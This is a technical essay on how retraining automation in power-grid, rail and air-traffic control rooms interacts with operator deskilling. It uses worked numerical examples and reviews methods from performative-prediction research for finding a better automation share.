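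Suppose that automation handles a share θ of the disturbances in a control room, such as overloaded lines or late trains, and operators handle the rest. The automation takes the easiest disturbances first. The first few cost almost nothing to handle and each further one costs more, so that the total cost is θ²/2. Operators make errors on 30% of disturbances when they handle all of them. As the automation's share grows, they practice less, and their error rate becomes:

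operators' error rate = 0.3 + kθ

The constant k is the rise in the error rate per unit of automation. If each operator error costs 1, the average loss per disturbance is:

PR(θ) = θ²/2 + (1 − θ)(0.3 + kθ)

The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and describe no real control room, where operators presumably make far fewer errors.

To retrain, engineers read the current error rate, e, from the log and choose the share, θ, that minimizes θ²/2 + (1 − θ)e. Its slope is θ − e, so the best share equals the error rate. The engineers extend the automation until automating the next disturbance would add as much to the loss as leaving it to an operator. In the convergence theorem's terms, β and γ are both 1 and ε is |k|, so retraining is guaranteed to converge if k is between −1 and 1.

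With k = 0.2 and no automation at the start, the successive shares are 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 0.372, approaching 0.375.

| Automation's share | Operators' error rate | Actual loss | Next share | Loss that the log predicts for the next share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.3000 | 0.3 | 0.2550 |
| 0.3 | 36% | 0.2970 | 0.36 | 0.2952 |
| 0.36 | 37.2% | 0.3029 | 0.372 | 0.3028 |
| 0.375 (stable) | 37.5% | 0.3047 | 0.375 | 0.3047 |

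Each update lowers the loss on the current log. The first also lowers the actual loss, from 0.300 to 0.297, but every later one raises it. The loop settles at a loss of 0.305, which is worse than having no automation. The best share is 0.167, with a loss of 0.292.

At the stable point, automating slightly less would barely raise the loss computed from the current log, because the slope of that loss is zero there. It would also give operators more practice, and each percentage point less automation would cut their error rate by 0.2 points on the 62.5% of disturbances they still handle. As with the coins, the log of a single model doesn't show that reduction.

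### When skill erodes faster, or grows

The table compares the stable share with the best one for several values of k.

| k | Stable share | Loss | Best share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.219 | 0.357 | 0.211 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.255 | 0.3 | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.305 | 0.167 | 0.292 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.420 | 0 | 0.300 |

At k = 0.5, every update makes the control room worse. Operators make more errors because they practice less, and the engineers respond to the errors by automating more. Retraining still converges, since the feedback ratio is only 0.5, but it settles with operators failing on 60% of the disturbances they handle. No automation would have been best. The distance bound does not rule this out, because at this k it allows the stable and best shares to differ by as much as 1, the whole range.

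For k between 0 and about 0.18, the amount of automation that retraining settles on is better than none. Between 0.18 and 0.3, that amount does harm, though a little automation would help. Above 0.3, any automation does harm. The theorem guarantees convergence in all these cases, so an operations team can't tell which case it is in by watching the updates shrink.

If k is negative, operators improve as they work with the tool. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how this could happen on a power grid. The tool proposes an action that operators would not have considered, the action works, and they add it to their own repertoire. At k = −0.2 the stable loss is 0.219, compared with 0.300 without automation. Retraining now settles on too little automation, because the log has no record of how much more the operators would learn from a larger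 automated share.

### When the automation goes down

Suppose the automation sometimes fails, leaving operators to handle every disturbance. At the stable point for k = 0.2, they make errors on 37.5% of disturbances, compared with 30% for operators who had never had the automation.

While the tool works, its effect on operators is easy to miss. Operators handle 62.5 of every 100 disturbances and make about 23 errors, down from 30 before the automation, so a manager who counted errors would see an improvement. When the tool is down, operators handle all 100 and make 37.5 errors.

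Including outages in the training data does not help. If a share p of disturbances occurs during outages, the loss that engineers minimize is:

(1 − p)[θ²/2 + (1 − θ)e] + pe

The last term contains the operators' errors during outages, but it doesn't contain θ, because retraining takes e as given. The best share for a given e is therefore still e, and retraining would still settle at 0.375, however common or harmful outages are. The performative optimum does change, because it counts the effect of θ on e. If 10% of disturbances occur during outages, the optimum falls from 0.167 to 0.13. If 1% do, but an error during an outage does 50 times as much harm as usual, the optimum is zero.

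A real outage could also bring more work than the control room had before automation. CANSO, the air navigation industry's association, quotes a manager who expects controllers' work to become easier when things go right but harder when something fails, because there will be more traffic and complexity. If automation let the control room take on 20% more disturbances, an outage would produce 45 errors where there were once 30.

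In two economic models, human skill is a reserve for such failures. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how much to involve workers whose output is below the AI's. If workers can't change employer, the firm's only reason to involve them is to have a useful fallback, and that reason weakens as the AI becomes more reliable. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization in which people and an automated checker look for errors together. In its numerical illustration, a more informative checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. But people there then get no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, they detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organization with the weaker checker. The organizations start rebuilding skill at once, and after ten periods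 the gap has narrowed to about 6 percentage points.

Decision-makers in both models anticipate the loss of skill, whereas retraining does not account for it. They let it happen because practice is expensive and outages are uncertain. Even the performative optimum can therefore leave a weak reserve if the loss function gives outages little weight. Gan and Gan also find that the timing of outages affects the incentive to practice. When the same total downtime comes in longer outages, skill is worth more to the organization during an outage but less while the checker works, which is when there would be the most time to build it.

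### Tools that learn from operators

Retraining occurs in this setting only if engineers refit a tool to operators' behavior. Published examples of this are rarer than one might expect from the many proposals for AI in control rooms.

The French grid company RTE worked on one in the 2010s. Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017), in *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support*, set out to imitate dispatchers, who prevent overloads by changing how lines connect at substations. RTE had archived the state of the grid every five minutes since 2011, but nobody had labeled which changes were meant to prevent an overload and which were maintenance or routine tests. The researchers inferred the labels in two steps:

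1. They took the grid's layout at one moment and combined it with the production and consumption recorded up to 24 hours later. If a simulator showed an overloaded line, dispatchers might have changed the layout in between to prevent it.
2. They searched the changes made in between for one that would have removed the overload, and recorded it as a remedial action.

The method assumes that dispatchers' decisions are optimal given the information they have, which is a reasonable starting point for records made before any tool existed. If dispatchers later accepted the tool's suggestions on busy shifts, the records would include those suggestions, and the next version of the tool would treat them as optimal human decisions. The researchers planned to test every suggestion in a simulator before showing it to dispatchers. This would catch actions that fail to remove the overload, but not ones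 that work less well than a dispatcher's own idea.

Imitation also picks up knowledge that isn't in any database. Donnot and colleagues give the example of a circuit breaker in bad condition, which dispatchers know about and rarely use. A model trained on the dispatchers' actions would learn to avoid it. But if dispatchers came to rely on the model, the record of their actions would be slower to reflect the next breaker to deteriorate.

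Later work on the grid describes learning from operators as a goal. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) says that an assistant must learn from operators' behavior and feedback, and should adapt to each operator's decision-making style. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) lists learning from the operator's actions as one of the eight core functions of a system for grids, railways and air traffic. It applies the framework to GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision tools in a grid control room, which offers operators several plans for preventing congestion. GridOptions generates its plans by optimization, and methods for the tool and the operators to learn from each other still need to be developed.

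Other grid tools imitate software. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024), de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova trained a neural network on the choices of two rule-based programs. Operators' habits can't enter that training set, because the programs follow their rules whatever operators do.

German rail offers a counterexample. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a tool that recommends changes to the order and routes of trains in six areas, each with 500 to 2,200 train journeys a day. The rail company must treat all train operators equally, and it ruled out using machine learning to make the decisions because they would be hard to explain. The tool solves an optimization problem within 60 seconds and uses a solution only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible. A machine learning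 model trained on the optimizer's past solutions supplies hints that speed up the search. Dispatchers can rate each recommendation with a thumbs up or down, but the published workflow has no step that trains the tool on those ratings. Dispatchers may still lose practice as they use the tool, so k could be positive even without a retraining loop.

The closest match to the theory is in air traffic control. The Maastricht center of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, has used a neural network since 2018 to predict flight paths up to six hours before a flight arrives. Belkoura (2021), in *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System*, explains that engineers train it on the paths aircraft actually flew, which depend partly on controllers' instructions. By 2021 it covered 10–15% of traffic. A second model predicts when "operational working habits" will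 lead a flight to cross a sector (a block of airspace with its own controllers) without those controllers handling it.

Both models feed forecasts of how busy each sector will be, and staff use such forecasts to decide whether to split or combine sectors, so the forecasts could change the behavior that the models later train on. Suppose 40 flights will cross a sector and the model predicts that its controllers will skip 10. Staff who expect 30 flights may combine the sector with its neighbor, and one team then handles all 40 with no handovers between the two. The next training set would record different habits, partly because of the forecast. Belkoura describes automated checks of predicted sector counts against actual ones, but these checks can't show whether the forecast changed the actual counts. The slides don't report any measurement of that effect.

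EUROCONTROL also uses each airport's flight and weather history to build models for spacing aircraft on final approach. Controllers use the resulting target distances, so any later flight history would reflect those targets.

Maastricht's planned next system, ARGOS, has the closest equivalent to the share θ in the illustration. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, ARGOS would propose solutions to controllers and carry them out itself under certain conditions, such as in night traffic. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* describes full automation of basic traffic situations, with controllers keeping the complex ones. The planned machine learning predicts aircraft speeds and rates of climb or descent, so engineers would still have to decide which situations count as basic. If they changed that definition based on controllers' recent performance, they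 would be retraining θ as in the illustration.

### How well control rooms fit the theory

The illustration satisfies the theorem's assumptions by construction. Real control rooms depart from them in several ways, some of which make retraining safer.

Strict procedures can remove the reaction. If operators follow a rule to check every alarm of a certain type, their checks don't depend on the tool, so the feedback for those alarms is zero. But rules that depend on the tool's output or its share of the work can cause sudden jumps, like the cutoffs in earlier examples.

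Shared habits can produce such jumps without any rule. Suppose a team keeps up its manual drills while the automation handles less than 35% of disturbances and drops them once it handles more, which raises the operators' error rate from 30% to 40%. If retraining starts from no automation, the automated share settles at 30%, with a loss of 0.255. Another control room starts with a supplier's default share of 40%. Its operators have dropped their drills and make errors on 40% of disturbances, so 40% is the best fit to its log and the share stays there, with a loss of 0.32. Both models are stable, and the engineers in either room would find no reason in their log to change anything.

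A safety rule with a cutoff can make the loop alternate, as other cutoffs do. If refresher training cut operators' error rate from 40% to 30%, but management ordered it only when the automation's share reached 35%, retraining would switch the share between 40% and 30%. If management ordered the training regardless of the share, the loop could settle at 30%.

Small teams make it hard to detect a reaction of the size in the illustration. Engineers would need about 620 independent disturbances before the change and 620 after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 37.5% from one of 30% at the usual 5% significance level. A busy control room might log that many minor disturbances in weeks, but its operators would hope never to see that many serious ones.

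Rare events cause a further problem because they barely affect the average. Suppose one disturbance in 1,000 is severe, and operators' error rate on severe disturbances rises from 10% to 50% as the automation's share rises from 0 to 0.4. The average error rate rises by only 0.04 percentage points, so k is 0.001 over all disturbances but 1 for severe ones. Retraining would converge almost immediately to nearly the lowest average loss, even though operators would be five times as likely to fail in a severe disturbance.

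Records of unusual situations can be thin, as the French data show. Donnot and colleagues simulated about 1.16 million situations from the first six months of 2012 in which dispatchers had not changed the grid's layout. In about 81,000 of them, at least one line came too close to its limit or exceeded it. This happened to 2,008 different lines, and the archive contained at least one individual change that would have solved the problem for only 964 of them. The search did not cover combinations of changes. A model that imitates dispatchers has little to learn from for the other lines.

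CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, reports a similar difficulty in air traffic. A team working to predict go-arounds, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing, found it hard to quantify how good its predictions were because go-arounds are so rare.

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, point out that passively collected logs of human behavior may be missing rare but safety-critical actions. They therefore repeatedly query a simulated person, choosing situations that expose gaps in the model of how that person behaves. Engineers could do this with real operators in a training simulator. But the method finds only behavior that the simulated person can produce, and the standard cognitive model in their driving example does not represent years of reliance on automation.

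Skill may also change over months or years, so an estimate of k from a log collected soon after an update can be lower than its eventual value. The illustration does not include this delay, because its error rate adjusts fully before each retraining.

### Whether anyone has measured k

No published study appears to have measured k in a control room. Gan and Gan reviewed evidence from medicine, aviation and nuclear power and found none that isolates the effect of a change in practice on people's later ability to detect errors unaided. The best-known medical result is the fall in unaided detection in Polish colonoscopy centers, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls a contested first signal.

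k depends on how much practice operators lose as the automation's share grows, and on how much their error rate rises for each unit of lost practice. Aviation has some evidence on the second factor. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. The pilots were not randomly assigned to different amounts of practice, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. The first factor is largely unrecorded. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but three years later the government's auditor found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often they did.

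An air traffic experiment comes close to measuring the effect of an outage. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the others, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, leaving the students to judge whether each pair would come too close. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took longer to resolve the missed conflicts.

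The result agrees with an earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, summarized by Griffiths and colleagues, which found that as automation increased, routine performance improved but people became less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. The students had only just learned the task, though, so a slower response after an hour of light work probably reflects attention rather than the loss of a long-held skill. An operator could recover attention within minutes of an alarm but might need months to rebuild a lost skill. The experiment also had no group working without automation, so it can't show how performance compares with a share of zero.

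Researchers who need a number for operators' reactions often assume one. In the grid competition run by Marot, Donnot and colleagues, software agents could warn a simulated human operator about an expected failure. The simulation consisted of an attention budget that held at most 3 units, lost 1 with each warning and regained 1.5 per day. These values served their purpose of discouraging constant alarms, but nobody derived them from observing operators. The budget also has no term for skill, so operators would be equally good in an emergency however long they had gone without solving a problem.

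Gan and Gan propose a way to fill the gap. An organization would plant known errors among otherwise verified cases and ask people to find them, both with and without the automated checker. It would score false alarms as well as misses, because someone who flagged everything would otherwise appear perfect. By repeating the test and recording how much each person had practiced in between, it could estimate how much skill people retain over each period and how much they gain from practice. To estimate k, it would also need to record how practice changes as the automation's share changes, preferably by giving similar teams different shares.

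Such tests would need to be large. With 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases, the test in the paper's example can distinguish an organization that detects half of errors unaided from one that meets a 90% requirement, but it can't detect the skill lost in a single period. An annual test of a few dozen cases would detect a collapse in skill but would be too small to detect the decline that led to it.

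### The case that the reaction is weak

Many engineers would expect k to be small in control rooms, which differ from the workplaces where people have seemed to lose skills. Operators are highly trained and follow procedures, and regulators in some industries require them to keep practicing. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactors. A licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to it. Every operator also takes an operating test each year, and requalification includes practice on specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly.

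Automation can also free up time for training. Hendrickx lists more simulator time among the benefits of ARGOS, since controllers would spend less time on routine traffic. If simulator sessions replaced half of the lost practice and were equally effective, k in the illustration would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The stable loss would then be 0.278, barely above the best possible 0.275 and well below the 0.300 without automation, so retraining would be a good policy.

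This argument is persuasive for skills that the training covers and that someone tests. But most rules set a fixed amount of practice, whatever the automation's share. Fixed training can lower operators' error rate at every share without changing how quickly that rate rises as the share grows. Suppose better training cuts the error rate without automation from 30% to 20%, but k stays at 0.2. Retraining then settles at a share of 0.25 and a loss of 0.219, well below the earlier 0.305. But the loss without any automation would now be 0.200, so the automation would make the control room's performance worse, even with excellent operators. To reduce k, the amount of practice would have to rise with the automation's share.

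The rules may also protect the wrong skills. Takeoffs and landings exercise a pilot's manual control, but Gan and Gan cite simulator evidence suggesting that pilots who rely on automation retain manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. The grid equivalent would be an operator who can still carry out every switching sequence but is slow to work out which one is needed. Marot, Rozier and colleagues consider over-reliance and deskilling among the most damaging risks for control rooms, even though operators there are already highly trained engineers. They recommend regular manual problem-solving as well as training.

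Training that starts during an outage also cannot help with the decisions operators have to make before it takes effect. In an example from Gan and Gan, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to help. A team that begins with exactly the skill it needs has only 73% of it by the fourth decision. To have enough skill for all four decisions, the team would have to begin with 37% more than the job requires, when the automation is still working and nothing in the log indicates a need for the extra skill.

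## Can a better point than the stable one be reached, and would it be safer?

In the illustrative control room, retraining settles with automation handling 37.5% of disturbances, for an average loss of 0.305. A share of 16.7% would lower the loss to 0.292. To find that better share, engineers have to estimate how people will react to each model, then choose the one that does best after they react. There are several methods for this, and in general, the less a method assumes about people, the more models engineers have to try out.

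### Estimating the reaction first

The two-stage method of Miller and colleagues assumes that a model shifts every record by an amount proportional to its parameters:

z = z₀ + μθ

Here z₀ is the record that a person would produce under θ = 0, and μ is the strength of the reaction. The method works as follows:

1. Engineers deploy a series of randomly varied models, log the resulting records and fit a straight line relating records to models. The slope of the line is their estimate of μ.
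2. They deploy θ = 0 and collect a set of base records.
3. For each candidate θ, they add μθ to the base records on a computer, calculate the loss and pick the candidate with the lowest.

The last step requires no further deployments.

An example from the same paper shows how large the gain can be. Suppose every record equals 0.75θ, the loss is −θz + θ²/2, and θ can be anything from −10 to 10. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to 0, which is the worst model in the range, as it was for the coins that follow the forecast closely. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which is 0 at the stable model and −25 at the best models, 10 and −10. If the range extended to 20, the gap would be 100. Engineers who had estimated the 0.75 could calculate this without deploying an extreme model, although they would be assuming that the linear relationship still holds at the extremes.

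In the credit-scoring simulator, when applicants reacted very weakly to the model, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand records, while a general search that used only the measured loss of each model had not fully converged after a million. This test gives the two-stage method an advantage, because the simulated applicants change their features by exactly the kind of formula the method assumes.

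*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces performative gradient descent, which improves the deployed model in small steps. It compares past versions of the model and their logs to estimate the part of the loss's slope that retraining leaves out. Suppose the automation's share, θ, is 0.3 and operators make errors on 36% of the disturbances they handle. With the data held fixed, the slope is 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06, so automating more appears to reduce the loss. But if the error rate rises by 0.2 per unit of θ, this adds 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to the slope, because operators still handle 70% of disturbances. The full slope is 0.08, so automating less would reduce the loss.

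The method needs at least as many past versions as the model has parameters. Engineers must also know the general form of the data, such as a bell curve whose average depends on the model. The convergence proof assumes that the performative risk is convex. In a simulated spam filter, the method reduced the loss by about 9% compared with ordinary gradient steps. Izzo and colleagues treat deployments as the main burden and consider the required number practical because many systems update every few days. Updating that often would be too fast for a control room whose operators take months to adapt.

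### Assuming less

If the performative risk isn't convex, small steps can lead to a model that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) avoid this by adapting bandit methods, which balance trying new options against using the best one found so far. They use each log to estimate how a candidate model would have done on the current data. They also assume a known cap on how strongly people react, which limits how much the data could change if that model were deployed.

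Suppose the control-room engineers know that the error rate changes by at most 0.5 per unit of automation. They have tried a share of 0.3, which had an error rate of 36% and a loss of 0.297. At a share of 0.8, the error rate would be at least 36% − 25% = 11%, so the loss would be at least 0.8²/2 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.342. The engineers can therefore rule out 0.8 without trying it. The same calculation rules out every share above 0.71, which is valuable if trying such a share would be dangerous.

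The table shows roughly how many trials each approach needs to come within 0.01 of the lowest loss, ignoring constants. A trial consists of deploying a model and collecting one record or a small batch of records.

| Method | Main assumption | 1 parameter | 20 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General search using measured losses | Performative risk is convex | 10,000 | 4 million |
| Two-stage method | Records shift in proportion to the model | 100 | 2,000 |
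| Bandit method | Reaction has a known cap | 1 million | 10⁴⁴ |

The bandit figures are for the worst case when people react strongly to the model. Far fewer trials are enough when only a small region of models is close to optimal, and when people barely react, one can learn almost everything from a single large log.

An assumption about people can be useful even if it is wrong. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study engineers who fit a simplified description of how people react to predictions and optimize as though it were true. In their example, the model predicts the probability that a coin lands heads, and the true probability is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.1θ², where θ is the prediction. Engineers who assume the relationship is linear get a fit of 0.5 + 0.175θ and calculate an optimal prediction of 0.635, while the true optimum is 0.634. If the coefficient on θ² is 0.3,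 they calculate 0.964 when the true optimum is 1, and their loss is 0.117 instead of the optimal 0.100.

Lin and Zrnic prove that the extra loss is at most twice the sum of two errors. The sampling error shrinks with more data, but the error from using the wrong description remains. If 5% of people behave in ways the description leaves out, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the guarantee allows an extra loss of up to 0.2 even with unlimited data. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) similarly bounds the distance between the calculated optimal model and the true one.

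For models that act, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* gives the first method proved to find a nearly optimal policy with a number of trials that grows polynomially with the required precision. The method tries pairs of slightly different policies, lets each run in the environment it produces, and moves toward the one that gets more reward. The proof assumes that the environment reacts smoothly, that every state comes up often enough, and that a penalty favoring varied actions outweighs the reaction. The number of trials grows as 1/precision⁴, so ignoring constants, a precision of 0.1 takes 10,000 trials and 0.01 takes 100 million. Only a simulation could run that many, and a simulation of a control room would need a realistic model of the operators.

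### The estimate for the control room

The illustration has a single adjustable number, so the plug-in calculation is short. Engineers observe an operator error rate of 0.30 with no automation and 0.36 at a share of 0.3:

k = (0.36 − 0.30)/0.3 = 0.2

best share = (0.3 − k)/(1 − 2k) = 0.1/0.6 = 0.167

Two trials are enough only because the data are noise-free and the relationship is a straight line. With 1,000 operator-handled disturbances logged at each share, the 95% margin of error for k would be about ±0.14, and the best share could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.27. Trying a share of 0.6 instead of 0.3 would halve the margin but raise the loss during the trial from 0.297 to 0.348.

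Measuring too early causes an error that a larger log would not fix. Suppose skill adjusts slowly, so that each month the error rate moves a tenth of the way to its settled value. The table shows what engineers would conclude at different times after raising the share from 0 to 0.3.

| Months after the change | Error rate | Estimated k | Share chosen | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31.6% | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.295 |
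| 12 | 34.3% | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.293 |
| 24 | 35.5% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.292 |
| Fully settled | 36% | 0.20 | 0.167 | 0.292 |

Even the three-month estimate leads to a better result than retraining, which ends at a loss of 0.305. But the mistake is more serious if skill erodes faster. If the true k were 0.4, the best share would be zero, with a loss of 0.300. Engineers who measured after three months would estimate k at 0.11 and choose a share of 0.24, giving a long-run loss of 0.330.

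*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) shows how to estimate the settled reaction without waiting for it, by separating the effect of the current model from the effect of people's previous behavior. In this example, the error rate rises by 0.6 points in the first month and 0.54 in the second. Each rise is 0.9 times the one before, so the total rise will be 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 points, which gives the correct k of 0.2.

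However, the extrapolation is sensitive to small errors. If sampling error changed the 0.9 to 0.95, the estimated k would double to 0.4, and at 0.85 it would fall to 0.13. A monthly rise of half a point would also be undetectable in most logs. The method fails if lost skills never return, as do the convergence results for slow adaptation.

A real tool may have thousands of parameters, but operators don't react to each one separately. Izzo and colleagues suggest that people respond to a few visible quantities, such as a score. Engineers could therefore estimate how operators react to, say, the share of alarms the tool flags, and calculate how each parameter affects that share.

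### Learning about operators without causing failures

All these methods learn by deploying models that may be worse. In the earlier example, one disturbance in 1,000 is severe, and operators fail on 10% of the severe ones without automation and 50% at an automation share of 0.4. If operators handle every severe disturbance, a live trial at 0.4 would need about 20,000 disturbances to include 20 severe ones. Operators would fail on about 10 of those 20 instead of 2, so the trial would cause the kind of accidents it was meant to help prevent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list exploration under safety constraints as a direction for future work.

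Small random changes to the displayed scores are a gentler kind of trial. If a tool always shows the same score for the same facts, engineers generally can't use its log to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the facts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that engineers can separate them if they record every prediction and randomize some. Tools that show only a few levels can also make this possible, as the Wisconsin risk categories did. A control room could add a few points to some scores and subtract a few from others, without changing any alarm that might be serious. This would measure the immediate reaction to a score, but not the gradual loss of skill.

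A training simulator can present severe faults without endangering anyone. It could show how well operators perform unaided today, and whether those who have worked for years with more automation do worse than those who have worked with less. But two weeks of testing could not show how five years with a new tool would affect their skills. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that engineers who know the reaction well enough to simulate it can test as many models as they like without deploying any. For operators, that would mean simulating the people as well as the grid, which would require measuring k first.

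Staggered rollouts help separate operators' reaction to automation from outside changes. Suppose site A raises its automated share from 0 to 0.3 and its operators' error rate rises from 30% to 38%. At site B, which has no automation yet, the rate rises from 30% to 32% because of a hot summer. Using site A alone, we would estimate that k is 0.27 and the best share is 0.07. Subtracting site B's rise gives the correct values, 0.2 and 0.167. The comparison fails if staff move between sites or the summer affects one site more than the other.

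Rodemann and colleagues analyze a routing app that tests a model in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The share of drivers in the trial who change their route serves as an estimate of the share who will do so elsewhere. Their limits on prediction error show that the more a model changes people, the less reliably engineers can generalize from the data.

Periods of manual work can reveal whether operators have lost skill, which is hard to tell from ordinary logs. Suppose half of all disturbances are easy, with a 20% error rate, and half are hard, with a 40% rate. If automation takes over 30% of disturbances, all of them easy, the operators' logged error rate rises from 30% to 34% even if they have lost no skill, because they now handle a harder mix. With the automation off, they would face the original mix. An error rate of 30% would then show that their skill was intact,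 and a higher rate would suggest that it had declined.

Each such period has a downside, and it also gives operators practice, so frequent periods change the skill they measure. That could be an advantage in a control room where operators need the practice anyway.

### A low loss can come from dependence

The performative optimum may be achievable and still not be safer. When model θ replaces model φ, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering becomes:

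PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term reflects learning and the bracket reflects steering. When the control room moves from the stable share to the best one, the loss on the current data rises from 0.305 to 0.326. Steering then reduces it by 0.035, to 0.292. The whole improvement comes from changing the operators, which is welcome here because they become more skilled.

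The same method could reward a harmful change. Suppose a tool recommends actions and predicts whether operators will accept each one, and engineers judge it by the mean squared error of those predictions. Of every 100 recommendations, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. With a plain display, operators accept the 80 and reject the 20. The tool's predictions can't separate the two groups, so it predicts an 80% chance of acceptance for each recommendation, and its error is 0.16. If the display instead makes acceptance the default, operators also accept 18 of the wrong ones. The tool now predicts 98%, and its error falls to 0.02 because operators have become more predictable, although its recommendations are no better.

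Ordinary retraining would not search for the second display, because it treats operators' behavior as fixed. A method aimed at the performative optimum would search for it, because it compares the options after people have reacted. Such a method can therefore be more dangerous than retraining when the loss is badly chosen.

Fybish and Susnjak describe Khosrowi's two attitudes to this kind of influence. The appraisal view is that influence can be good, and the mitigation view is that modelers should try to counteract it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because mitigation may give up real benefits and appraisal may let values shape a model until it loses credibility. For example, a tool that exaggerated fault probabilities to keep operators alert might prevent failures for a while, but operators who noticed the exaggeration could stop believing it.

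### How much power a tool has

*Performative Power* (2022) offers a way to measure how far an organization can steer people. For each action it could take, such as deploying a new algorithm, one calculates how much each person's data would change and averages over everyone. Performative power is the largest such average:

P = max over actions of the average distance between people's current data and their data after the action

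For example, suppose the data are the share of low-scoring alarms that each of 20 operators opens. Reordering the alarm list would lower this share by 20 points for half of the operators, or 10 points on average. Hiding low-scoring alarms would lower it by 40 points for everyone. If those are the only available actions, P is 0.4.

Under suitable conditions, an organization's maximum gain from steering is proportional to P. If P is zero, the organization can do no better than fit its model to current data. In a simple market model, the paper finds that a monopoly has the most power, personalized decisions increase that power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes have none. Control-room operators are closer to the monopoly case, since they can't switch to a rival's tool during a shift. Their main alternative is to ignore the tool, and rules that penalize overrides would make that harder.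 An assistant that adapted to each operator's style might help them more, but it could also steer them more.

The result depends on which distance is measured. In the example with severe disturbances, automation raises the error rate by 40 points on those disturbances but by only 0.04 points on average, so P would be 0.4 by the first measure and 0.0004 by the second. P would be more useful for safety if it were based on the change in operators' unaided performance on severe disturbances rather than the change in all their records.

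### Changing the loss

Engineers can penalize a model for operators' dependence on it by adding the operators' unaided error rate, multiplied by a weight w, to the loss. In the illustration, the unaided error rate is 0.3 + 0.2θ, the same as operators' error rate on the disturbances they handle.

| Weight w | Best share | Unaided error rate at the best share | Where retraining settles |
|---|---|---|---|
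| 0 | 0.167 | 33.3% | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 31.7% | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 30% | 0.375 |

The last column never changes, for the same reason that including outages in the training data made no difference. As Miller and colleagues point out, a term that depends only on the data does not affect which models are stable. A company could therefore add unaided performance to its official objective and still keep retraining toward the same point.

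A penalty on automation would work, because it differs between candidates. If engineers add 0.167θ to the loss, the best fit to the log becomes the error rate minus 0.167, and retraining settles at (0.3 − 0.167)/0.8 = 0.167, the original optimum. The penalty equals the harm that retraining ignores, which is k times the share of disturbances that operators still handle. But engineers need to know k to set the penalty. If k were really 0.4, the same penalty would lead to an automated share of 0.22 and a loss of 0.327, when the best choice would have been no automation.

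To use the new loss, someone must also decide how many routine errors to accept to prevent one failure during an outage. The answer depends on how often outages happen and how much harm they do, but the log may contain no serious outage from which to estimate this. Operators could also become good at handling the faults in the test and worse at handling others, and engineers who optimized the combined loss would have a reason to choose tools that caused this.

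With a minimum standard, management would not need to choose a weight. If it required an unaided error rate of at most 32%, the largest permitted share in the illustration would be 0.1. But a small test would be unreliable, as with Gan and Gan's planted errors. With 50 planted faults and a limit of 16 errors, a team whose true error rate was 38% would pass about a quarter of the time, and a team whose true rate was 30% would fail about a third of the time.
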